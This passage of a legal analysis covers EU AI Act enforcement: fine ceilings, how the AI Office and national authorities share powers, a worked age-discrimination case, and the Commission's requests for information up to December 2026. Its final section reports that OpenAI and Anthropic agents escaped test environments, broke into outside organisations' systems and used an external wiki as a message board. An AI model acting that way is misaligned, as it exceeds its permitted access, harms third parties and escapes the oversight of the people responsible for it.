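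| Conduct | Ceiling | With a turnover of EUR 40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | EUR 35 million or 7% | EUR 2.8 billion |
| Other breaches, disobeying a decision, breaking binding commitments | EUR 15 million or 3% | EUR 1.2 billion |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | EUR 7.5 million or 1% | EUR 400 million |

The 7% ceiling is somewhat uncertain. *Article 75c* refers to all the fines in Article 99, but then places the infringement of "any applicable provision" in the 3% tier. The provider of Chatbot X could argue that the 3% tier therefore covers the prohibited practices too, but then the reference to the 7% tier would have no effect.

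The lower maximum fine for misleading answers gives companies a reason to mislead the Commission rather than refuse a binding request. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its turnover, while one that gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 1%, unless the Commission can also treat that answer as a refusal. A company hiding a prohibited practice risks up to 1% for the misleading answer, compared with up to 7% for the practice itself.

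Smaller companies are treated more leniently than under the rules for models. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The Omnibus extended this to slightly larger "small mid-cap" companies for the 3% and 1% tiers. A small mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 100 million can therefore be fined up to EUR 3 million for an ordinary breach, while Article 101 would allow a fine of up to EUR 15 million if it broke the rules for models.

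The AI Office can also impose daily penalties if a company does not answer a binding request, submit to an inspection, keep its commitments or carry out a non-compliance decision. The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of EUR 40 billion:

- Average daily turnover is EUR 40 billion ÷ 365, or about EUR 109.6 million.
- 5% of that is about EUR 5.5 million a day.

A company that answered three weeks after the date set in the decision could owe about EUR 115 million. After 73 days, the total would reach 1% of annual turnover, the maximum fine for a misleading answer.

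Article 75c words the limit clumsily, as 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year per day". Taken literally, the second option would allow EUR 2 billion a day, which would be disproportionate and implausible.

### The draft procedural rules

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75d AI Act Safeguards and further specification* gives companies a right to see the evidence through a "negotiated disclosure", in which the company and the AI Office agree on terms that protect business secrets. If they cannot agree, the AI Office sets the terms. The file excludes internal documents and the AI Office's correspondence with national authorities.

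On 12 October 2026, the Commission published a draft implementing regulation setting out the details. According to Rijo, its nine articles deal with access to the file, business secrets and time limits. Comments were due by 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the regulation before the end of the year.

The draft would make the procedure for AI systems similar to the one already in force for models. Only a company's outside advisers would see the file. The time limits for fines would also be similar, and each of six investigative steps would restart the period.

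In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly supported the rules on file access and time limits. They asked for equal treatment of the parties over deadlines and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. For example, the file in a case like Chatbot X might contain statements from women whose pictures the tool altered, or test results from a rival. The women or the rival might not come forward if the accused company's advisers could read everything.

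### Tests before a system reaches the market

Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale. Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for this assessment for the systems it supervises. This mainly concerns biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd or infers emotions from a voice, and only where the provider cannot or does not rely on official technical standards. Most other high-risk systems under the same-company rule need only the provider's own assessment.

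The Commission must entrust the tests to notified bodies, the specialist organisations that certify products under EU law, so the AI Office will not run them itself. The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body performs it badly.

This arrangement is awkward for the AI Office if a certified product later causes harm. The Office would have to investigate a system that a notified body had approved on the Commission's behalf, and a finding against the provider could also show that the body had assessed the system poorly.

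### How the powers over models and systems compare

| | Models (Articles 91 to 93 and 101) | Systems (Articles 75a to 75d) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | No power to enter premises | Remote and on-site, within the Union |
| Requests for information | One form, probably binding | Voluntary or by binding decision |
| Other binding decisions | Access to a model; commitments on systemic risk; fines | Access to a system; keeping data; commitments; non-compliance and correction; fines |
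| Daily penalties | None in Article 101 | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Ceiling for misleading answers | 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million | 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million |
| Breaking binding commitments | No express fine | Up to 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million, plus daily penalties |

The AI Office therefore has better tools for getting information about a chatbot than about the model inside it, although the Act reserves its strictest safety duties for the most capable models. Legislators wrote the rules for models in 2024 and did not update them to match when they added the new powers for systems.

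A company that offers both a model and a system built on it is more exposed than one that sells only a model, because a search concerning the system might turn up evidence about the model. If the AI Office searched the offices of the provider of Chatbot X over the image tool, officials might find a memo showing that the company had hidden failed cyber tests of Model X. Article 75a limits the use of such material to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the Regulation includes the duties for models. In competition law, the Court of Justice held in *Dow Benelux* (1989) that the Commission may open a new inquiry after finding evidence by chance. The AI Office could therefore probably follow up the memo with a request under Article 91.

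The AI Office could not search the company's premises to find that memo. An inspection has to serve the Office's tasks in supervising AI systems, and a weak cyber filter in a general-purpose chatbot is mainly a matter for Article 55, which applies to models. If the company sold access to Model X only through an API and had no chatbot or other system of its own, the AI Office would have no power to inspect its premises.

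## How do national authorities investigate, and how do they obtain model information?

A national authority investigating the CV-ranking tool can enter the software firm's offices and copy its files, but the large developer that answers to the AI Office holds the test results for the language model inside the tool. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) calls this division a "hybrid enforcement model". The Act gives national authorities several ways to get information from the AI Office or get it to act, each with its own conditions.

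### What a national authority can do alone

Most national powers come from the Market Surveillance Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which Article 74 of the AI Act applies to AI systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex (2024), every Member State must give its authorities at least the power to:

- demand documents, data and technical information about a product, wherever the company stores them;
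- enter business premises and carry out inspections without warning;
- buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them;
- open an investigation on their own initiative;
- order a company to correct a fault, and restrict, withdraw or recall the product if it does not;
- impose penalties.

If nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, an authority can also order the removal of online content about a product and, if the company disobeys, have access to the website blocked. A Member State may let its authorities use these powers directly, or require them to go through another public body or a court, so the same search might need a judge's permission in one country but only an official's approval in another.

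The European Commission's *Article 74* adds powers suited to software. Authorities may carry out inspections and take samples remotely. Providers must give them "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it, through an API where appropriate. Authorities may request only what they need for their tasks.

The conditions for obtaining source code are stricter. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. For the ranking tool, the code would show how the software turns the model's answers into scores, but little about why those answers favour one CV over another, because that depends on the model's weights.

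Access to data is similarly limited. The phrase "data sets used for the development of high-risk AI systems" is broad enough to include the text used to train the language model, but the software firm has never had that text. It can hand over only the CVs it used to adjust and test its own product.

An authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before ordering a correction. It can then require the company to repair the product, warn users, or take the product off the market. It can order any of these measures without knowing why the product fails. If officials can show that the ranking tool treats older applicants unfairly, they can order the company to fix it or stop selling it, even if the cause lies in someone else's model.

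If the software firm is based in another Member State and an authority cannot get the firm's files, it can ask its counterpart there for help. Within 30 days, the counterpart must supply whatever information it considers relevant. The requesting authority can also ask it to take enforcement measures. If a type of high-risk system presents a serious risk in two or more Member States, national authorities and the Commission can propose a joint investigation, which the AI Office helps to coordinate.

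### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

A rejected applicant might instead take a complaint of age discrimination to a national equality body. The Omnibus changed how these bodies get information. Under the original Article 77, they could request documentation on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 77*, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary, "without undue delay".

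The new route is less direct, but it has advantages for an equality body with few technical staff. The amended wording covers "any information or documentation" that exists under the Act, not only for high-risk uses, and entitles the body to a machine-readable copy. An authority with inspection powers is also more likely than the equality body to get an answer from a reluctant company. Recital 36 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

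If the documents do not show whether a breach of fundamental rights has occurred, the body can make a reasoned request for tests of a high-risk system. The market surveillance authority must organise the tests within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. An equality body could, for example, ask for a test in which the tool ranks pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age.

Article 77 does not specify whom the body should ask about a system that the AI Office supervises. The most natural reading is that it should ask the AI Office, since recital 33 gives the Office the responsibilities of a market surveillance authority for those systems.

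### Which countries have appointed authorities

All 27 Member States have named their fundamental rights bodies, but many have been slower to appoint the authorities that are supposed to help them. The Future of Life Institute found that by 17 June 2026, nine Member States had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify products. Another 12 had made partial progress, such as a draft law or one appointment. These included Germany and France, which still had bills to pass. The remaining six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither authority.

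Even these figures are uncertain. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish news report, stated on 6 August that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that fails to appoint an authority.

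Cyprus and Ireland have organised the work differently. In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications is the market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the single point of contact. Ireland gave market surveillance to 15 existing bodies, and its government announced in September 2025 that it was among the few fully ready to enforce the Act, according to Euronews (2025). The enterprise minister became the single point of contact until a new national AI office could take over that role and coordinate the 15 bodies.

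Cyprus has one office for complaints, so a job applicant knows where to go, but that office has to understand recruitment software, medical devices and everything else. Irish regulators can specialise, but a case that touches two sectors needs coordination, and a formal referral to the AI Office has to go through the single point of contact.

Most governments have chosen something closer to the Irish design. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) classed 67% of 30 countries (the 27 Member States plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as "federated", meaning that existing sectoral regulators share the work, and about 27% as centralised. The categories are debatable. For example, Cabas Arráiz counts the Netherlands as centralised, while the Future of Life Institute describes a Dutch draft law with ten sectoral authorities.

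### Asking the model's developer directly

A national authority may ask the developer of a general-purpose model for its documentation. Whether it can force the developer to answer is doubtful.

A national authority could base a direct request to the model's developer on Article 53(1)(a), because the technical documentation it requires is for national authorities as well as the AI Office. The argument from Article 74 is more ambitious. That article extends the Market Surveillance Regulation to all operators listed in Article 2(1) of the Act, including companies that place general-purpose models on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). On this reading, an authority investigating the ranking tool could demand relevant information from the model's developer much as it could from the software firm.

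But Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", which contains Article 53 (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). A national authority therefore cannot fine a developer for refusing to hand over Article 53 documentation. The ambitious reading of Article 74 would also leave little purpose for Article 75(3), which helps national authorities that cannot get information about a model.

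Under the documentation form in the Code of Practice, national authorities also get the information through the AI Office. A signatory will probably respond to a direct request by referring the authority there. The request is still worth sending, because a refusal helps the authority prove that it has tried every other way to get the information.

From December 2027, the authority will have another way to put pressure on a developer. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the developer that supplies the model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The authority could tell the provider to use its rights under that contract. If there is no contract, the authority could arguably act against the developer too, because Article 25 is outside Chapter V. The Omnibus introduced fines of up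 to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching this duty. The duty's exemption for free and open-source software does not cover general-purpose models.

### Routes to the AI Office

If the developer and the software firm cannot or will not provide the information, the authority can turn to the AI Office. The Act has separate routes for information about a model, for action against a model provider, and for AI systems in which the AI Office has a role:

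| Route | Condition | What the authority can expect | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 75(3) | It cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model | The information that the AI Office considers relevant | 30 days |
| Article 88(2) | It needs the AI Office to use its powers over models, and this is proportionate | No guaranteed response | None |
| Article 75(2a) | It has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises | A decision on whether the AI Office will act, with reasons if it will not | Four months |
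| Article 75(2) | It has sufficient reason to think that a general-purpose system with a high-risk use breaks the rules | A joint evaluation | None |

#### Information about a model

Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 75*, an authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request for model information only after making "all appropriate efforts" to get it itself. The AI Office must then enforce access to the information and supply it without delay, within 30 days at most.

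The AI Office decides which information is relevant to whether the high-risk system complies. An authority that asks for all of a developer's bias tests might receive only the one that concerns recruitment. This protects the developer's trade secrets, but the authority cannot tell whether something useful is missing. A precise request reduces this problem. A request for "all tests of version 4 that compare answers by the age of the person described" leaves much less to interpretation than a request for "information on bias".

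The procedure follows the mutual assistance rules in the Market Surveillance Regulation, with the necessary adjustments. The authority must first carry out all reasonable investigations, then use a standard electronic form to send the AI Office everything that would help it. Under those rules, the recipient may refuse if the request does not show why the information is necessary, or if answering would substantially impair its own work. The AI Office has a small staff and 27 Member States to serve, so it might be inclined to refuse for the second reason, but it would have to demonstrate reasonable grounds.

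Thirty days is enough if the AI Office already has the developer's Model Report or technical file, but tight if it must first write to the developer under Article 91. Additional questions under that article must serve to assess the developer's own compliance, while the national authority wants to assess somebody else's product. If the test results are not in the documentation, the AI Office therefore has to link them to one of the developer's duties, such as the duty to tell downstream providers about the model's limitations, or rely on Article 75(3) itself. Article 101 expressly allows a fine for ignoring an Article 91 request but does not mention requests under Article 75(3), so the AI Office would be wise to cite both Article 91 and Article 75(3).

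This route covers only high-risk systems, so national authorities will have little opportunity to use it before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

#### Action against a model provider

Article 88(2) is not restricted to high-risk uses. An authority can ask the Commission to use any of its powers over models where this is "necessary and proportionate" to help with the authority's tasks. It could ask the Commission to request information under Article 91, evaluate the model, or request changes. For example, the authority might be investigating a chatbot that breaches the transparency rules by failing to tell people they are talking to a machine.

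Article 88(2) suits faults that affect many products. If three unrelated recruitment tools built on the same model all give lower scores to older applicants, it makes more sense to examine the model than to correct each tool separately. But Article 88 sets no deadline for an answer and does not expressly require one. An authority that needs specific documents for a high-risk case should therefore use Article 75(3), and use Article 88(2) only for problems that the model's developer ought to fix.

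#### Referral of a suspected breach

Article 75(2a) covers systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the model. A national authority cannot act against the provider of such a system, so it refers the case through its country's single point of contact. The referral must name the provider and the referring authority, describe the facts and any harmful effects, identify the rules the provider may have broken, and explain why the authority suspects a breach.

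The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the referral. Within four months, it must say whether it intends to act and, if not, explain why. If it acts, it reports major developments to the single point of contact, without confidential details. Recital 34's examples are the opening of proceedings, a fine, and a decision to take the system off the market. The article sets no deadline for finishing the case.

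Another provision, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, has a lower threshold. Its second paragraph allows an authority that has "reason to suspect" a breach to ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The paragraph does not mention the single point of contact, a minimum content or a deadline for the reply. The Omnibus does not explain how the two provisions relate to each other.

Article 75a(2) can sensibly be read as allowing an early tip, and Article 75(2a) as governing a formal referral that entitles the authority to an answer. An authority with two credible complaints about a chatbot could then send a tip immediately and a full referral once it has better evidence. The AI Office might instead argue that Article 75(2a) sets out the only procedure, and return anything that falls short of it. An authority that wants the four-month deadline to apply should meet the higher threshold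 in Article 75(2a) from the start.

Article 75(2a) also contains a wrong cross-reference. It requires the authority to assist the AI Office "in accordance with paragraph 1a", which deals with incident reports. The duty to assist is in paragraph 1b.

#### Joint evaluation

Article 75(2) covers general-purpose systems that customers can use directly for a high-risk purpose. For example, a software company might build an all-round office assistant on another developer's model, and employers might start using it to rank job applicants. The national authority supervises the assistant because different companies made the assistant and the model. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the assistant breaks the rules, it must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate the assistant, and must inform the AI Board and other national authorities.

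Cooperation is compulsory here, while the other routes are optional for an authority. The article doesn't specify who leads the evaluation, who pays for it, or what happens if the two sides reach different conclusions. The national authority presumably still takes any decision against the assistant's provider, since nothing in paragraph 2 transfers that power.

### Information from the AI Office to national authorities

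The AI Office must also keep national authorities informed when it supervises an AI system. When it formally asks a company for information, it must send a copy of the request to the authority in the Member State where the company or its legal representative is located. It must also inform that authority before an inspection. It must notify the authority of each market concerned before it decides to ban, restrict, withdraw or recall a system. A national authority can object, but the AI Office does not need its consent.

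The provider of a high-risk system normally reports a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the AI Office instead, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority where the provider or its representative is based. Suppose an exam-scoring system supervised by the AI Office wrongly fails hundreds of students in Portugal, and its American provider has its representative in Dublin. Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but doesn't require it to inform the Portuguese one. The AI Office can still inform both, and the general duty to consult the authorities involved gives it a good reason to do so.

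Under the ordinary rules, an authority that receives an incident report must take appropriate measures within seven days, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*. If the incident involves a breach of fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the bodies that protect those rights. Article 75(1a) applies these rules, with the necessary changes, to incidents reported to the AI Office, so the Portuguese equality body might hear of the exam scores before the country's market surveillance authority does.

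A national authority may also carry out an inspection or other investigation in its own territory at the AI Office's request, using its powers under national law. This would help if the AI Office needed an inspection in Vilnius and had nobody who spoke Lithuanian. If a company obstructs the AI Office's own inspectors, the national authority must help them and call the police where appropriate. It must also assist when an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, such as the records of a city that uses a chatbot for housing applications.

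These arrangements depend on each country having a national authority to inform or ask for help, and some countries did not yet have one in 2026. They also apply only to AI systems. Article 91 does not require the AI Office to tell national authorities when it questions a developer about a model, so an authority could spend weeks asking for test results that the AI Office already has.

### Disagreements between authorities

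The Commission settles disputes between national authorities over a product. Under Article 79, if a company fails to correct an AI system that presents a risk, the authority that restricts the system must notify the Commission and the other Member States. If nobody objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified. The other national authorities must then also act against the system under Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation.

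If another national authority objects to the measure, or the Commission believes it is contrary to Union law, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the authority that took the measure and the company. The Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure is justified. If it is, every Member State must take appropriate action against the system; otherwise, the authority must withdraw the measure. For prohibited practices, other authorities have 30 days to object and the Commission has 60 days to decide.

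The Act has no comparable procedure for a dispute between a national authority and the AI Office. They might disagree about whether a company belongs to the same undertaking as a model's developer, which determines who supervises its product. Or the AI Office might supply a one-page summary when the authority wanted the full test results. The AI Board can only discuss such disputes.

The remaining option is to go to court. A Member State's government can challenge a Commission decision before the Union's courts, or sue the Commission for failing to act when the law requires it to. A company can also argue in a national court that the wrong authority fined it, and that court can refer the question of who supervises the company to the Court of Justice. Either route would probably take more than a year, which may be acceptable for settling the meaning of "undertaking" but is far too slow for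 an authority that needs a test report this month.

### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

This invented case takes place in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply. In January, a software firm launched a CV-ranking tool that used a large developer's language model. In April, the firm switched to a newer version of the model, and the developer withdrew the old one. In May, a 58-year-old woman complains to the national authority that the tool rejected her for 12 jobs in March. Day 1 is a Monday.

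| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The authority receives the complaint and opens an investigation. |
| 4 | It demands the firm's documentation, test data, logs and contract with the developer, and allows ten working days. |
| 18 | The firm answers. It tested the tool for bias by sex but not by age. |
| 22 | Officials buy access to the tool under a cover identity and begin to test it. |
| 25 | They ask the developer directly for its bias tests of the old model. |
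| 39 | The developer declines and refers them to the AI Office. |
| 43 | The authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). |
| 50 | The AI Office finds no results by age in the developer's technical file and sends the developer a request for information. |
| 64 | The developer supplies three sets of bias tests. |
| 71 | The AI Office forwards the one set that concerns age, two days before its deadline. |
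| 78 | The authority sends the firm its intended decision and allows ten working days for comments. |
| 92 | The firm comments. |
| 99 | The authority adopts its decision. |

By day 18, the authority can show that the firm never tested for age bias, but it cannot tell whether the tool discriminated against anyone. In the March logs, older applicants received lower scores than younger ones. They also applied for different jobs and had different experience, so the authority can't use the logs to isolate the effect of age.

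The officials' own test avoids that problem. They submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the year of graduation. The older applicant ranks lower in 510 pairs and higher in the other 490. If age made no difference, the expected number would be 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. The difference of 10 could easily be due to chance, so the current tool looks fair on this measure. But the woman's CV went through the old model, which the officials can no longer test.

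The request on day 43 should succeed because the authority can explain what it needs, why its own tests cannot provide it, and whom it has asked. If the old model were still available, the AI Office could reasonably tell the authority to test it itself.

In the developer's test of 2,000 similar pairs on the old model, the older applicant ranked lower in 1,160, or 58%. Chance would produce about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the gap is far too large to be an accident. But this is evidence about the model rather than the tool, because the firm's software adds its own scoring rules. The authority can check whether those rules would have removed the difference by examining the firm's source code from March. It now meets the conditions for access to the code because its other evidence has proved insufficient.

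The decision must state its exact grounds, but the authority also has to protect the developer's confidential information. The authority can tell the firm that the old model ranked older applicants lower in 58% of pairs without revealing how the developer built the test. If the firm disputes the figure, the authority may have to ask the developer for permission to disclose more detail.

On day 99, the authority fines the firm, orders it to test for age bias before every model change, and requires it to warn the employers that used the tool between January and April. The national equality body can then request the file under Article 77 and use it to help the woman. The developer knew about the age gap but never told the firms that built products on its model. The authority can't punish the developer for this, so it also asks the AI Office to investigate under Article 88(2).

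The authority waits two weeks for a developer that was always likely to refuse, and four weeks for the AI Office. It could save some of that time by writing to the developer on day 4, when it first contacts the firm.

### The same tool from a single company

If the developer had bought the software firm before the launch, the tool and the model would come from the same undertaking. Recruitment is not among the exceptions, so the AI Office would be the tool's only supervisor. The national authority that receives the complaint on day 1 would have no power to fine the firm or demand its files.

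The authority still supervises the employers, because they are deployers outside the developer's group. It can ask them for the March rankings and for evidence that a person reviewed those rankings. Suppose that by day 22 it has records from five employers, all showing low scores for older applicants. It sends a referral through the single point of contact under Article 75(2a). The AI Office has until about day 144 to say whether it will act, which is about six weeks after the authority would have finished the case in the first version.

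The AI Office could be much quicker because it can obtain the tool's files and the model's tests from the same company, without passing requests between authorities. If the company resists, the AI Office can use daily penalties and inspections. If the company has kept a copy of the old model on its own servers, the AI Office can order access to the March version of the tool and test it directly. The woman can also complain directly to the AI Office on day 1, and it can start work without a referral.

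If it does start, the national authority is told about major steps but gets no confidential information, so it may not see the age tests. That could hamper its case against an employer that relied on the rankings without checking them. Article 75(3) might help, because it refers to an authority's investigation of a high-risk system without saying that the provider must be the target. The AI Office could object that the authority is investigating the employer, not the system. The authority's best answer would be that it cannot judge whether the employer supervised the tool properly without knowing what was wrong with the tool.

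## How has the AI Office used its powers since August 2026?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent requests for information and, as far as is publicly known, used none of its other powers over model providers. It first wrote to dozens of companies about their general practices. It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In early December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies.

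### The first requests

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests for information to Monday 24 August. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported from an interview with Virkkunen that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. On 1 September, Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had to answer. The Commission said there were more than 30 but did not name them.

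According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two strands of requests, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Reports differ on how many companies received each. Euractiv reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions, while later reports give that figure for the requests as a whole. The difference may arise because, according to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Probably most companies answered a common set of questions and only a few had to answer the safety questions as well. The Commission has not said how many.

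The letters themselves are not public, but Virkkunen has described their subjects:

| Subject | What the Commission wants to know | Likely basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How the company stops people, or an AI, from stealing the model; whether models run in environments they cannot break out of | Article 55: protecting the model and its infrastructure |
| Outside evaluation | How much access outside evaluators get, and what the company does with their safety recommendations | Article 55: evaluating the model and reducing its risks |
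| Use after release | How the company monitors what people do with the model | Article 55: assessing and reducing risks |
| Copyright and training data | How the company complies with copyright law, and where its training summary is | Article 53 |

Virkkunen made the point about environments that models cannot break out of when she spoke to the scientific panel on 9 October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). She had already made the other points in her August interview.

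The copyright letters went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. These developers were easy to identify, because anyone can check whether a summary is on a company's website. Some recipients may not have to comply yet, because models that reached the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.

The Commission was more selective with the safety letters. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had not written to every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies were also formally asked for information.

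This approach fits the "constructive dialogue" that a Commission official promised before the powers took effect (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It also saves a small office from demanding information it already has. But a company in regular contact with officials may give its most important answers informally, when it faces no threat of a fine for misleading them.

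The letters' title, "Simple request for information", left some doubt about whether companies had to reply. Euractiv describes a cautious procedure in which the Commission can fine a company for not replying only after sending it a second request. The deadlines in the August letters are not public.

### The summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed were problematic, the earliest from April, according to an online news post, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

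OpenAI and Anthropic had both contacted the Commission by the time its fining powers began. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with the two companies about the incidents (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The same online post cites an official as saying that each company had reported its incidents privately before they became public. Euractiv separately reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, which is consistent with the official's account. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, and neither company's notification is public.

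In another case, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an outside wiki as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about this. "We have seen many losses of control recently," Regnier told reporters, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*.

Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership knew of the episode weeks before confirming it. If the episode qualified as a serious incident, a report in late August might have missed the Code of Practice's deadline, which is five or 15 days depending on the type of harm. Nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can currently check the report's date or the episode's severity.

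Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. On 11 September, he said it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

By October the Commission saw no need for a new law. On 9 October, Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and self-improving AI (European Commission). The panel could have issued a qualified alert afterwards, but none has been announced.

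### When did OpenAI and Anthropic receive formal requests?

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. It was not clear whether this referred to new requests to the two companies or to the August letters.

Virkkunen's speech in Dublin that day suggests that the requests date from August. She said the AI Office had sent requests "addressing issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She had mentioned the same three safety subjects to Euractiv in August, and none of them is specific to the hacks. She did not name the companies.

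Other evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests later. In August, Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers with which it was already in close dialogue. In mid-September, the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies, but it had not said whether either had received a formal request. According to Constantin, Euronews reported that the AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. That sequence would make little sense if both companies had been in the first round, three weeks after the powers took effect.

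The later date seems more likely. If so, the requests went out by 9 October, because Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported them that afternoon. Virkkunen had confirmed in an interview with the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Dublin, she may have described the old and new letters together. The Commission has not published the dates, so it remains possible that the requests were sent in August.

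A further set of questions came to light in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information on:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where the Union was affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

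These questions are much more specific than the subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin. The first three would help the Commission decide whether there was a breach and whether it is continuing. The fourth concerns future supervision, because a company's assurances about what a model would do in a test are less reliable if the company can no longer follow the model's reasoning. It is unclear whether the Commission asked these questions in a new formal request or in a follow-up to an earlier one.

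### The position in early December

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission might open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No proceedings had begun under the Implementing Regulation, although the press had been calling the matter an investigation since October.

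| Step | What is publicly known by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | More than 30 companies; the letters and most recipients' names are unpublished |
| Replies | OpenAI and Anthropic have answered; the content is unpublished, as are the other companies' replies |
| Evaluation under Article 92 | None announced |
| Changes, restrictions or withdrawal under Article 93 | None announced |
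| Binding commitments or interim measures | None announced |
| Formal proceedings | None opened; possible in December or January |
| Fines | None announced |
| Qualified alerts by the scientific panel | None announced |
| Referrals or requests by national authorities | None announced |

The absence of national referrals is unsurprising because the incidents concerned models, which national authorities do not supervise, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Member States compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, according to Uuk, but the published summary does not include any particular case.

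Some testing is under way outside Article 92. By 10 September, ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are also testing Chinese models with downloadable weights alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*).

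The AI Office could learn a good deal from these tests, but they may not be enough for it to act on. It needs a formal evaluation before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk, so it would probably have to repeat the important tests or appoint ENISA's staff as its experts. The Office seems to be preparing to run its own evaluations. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

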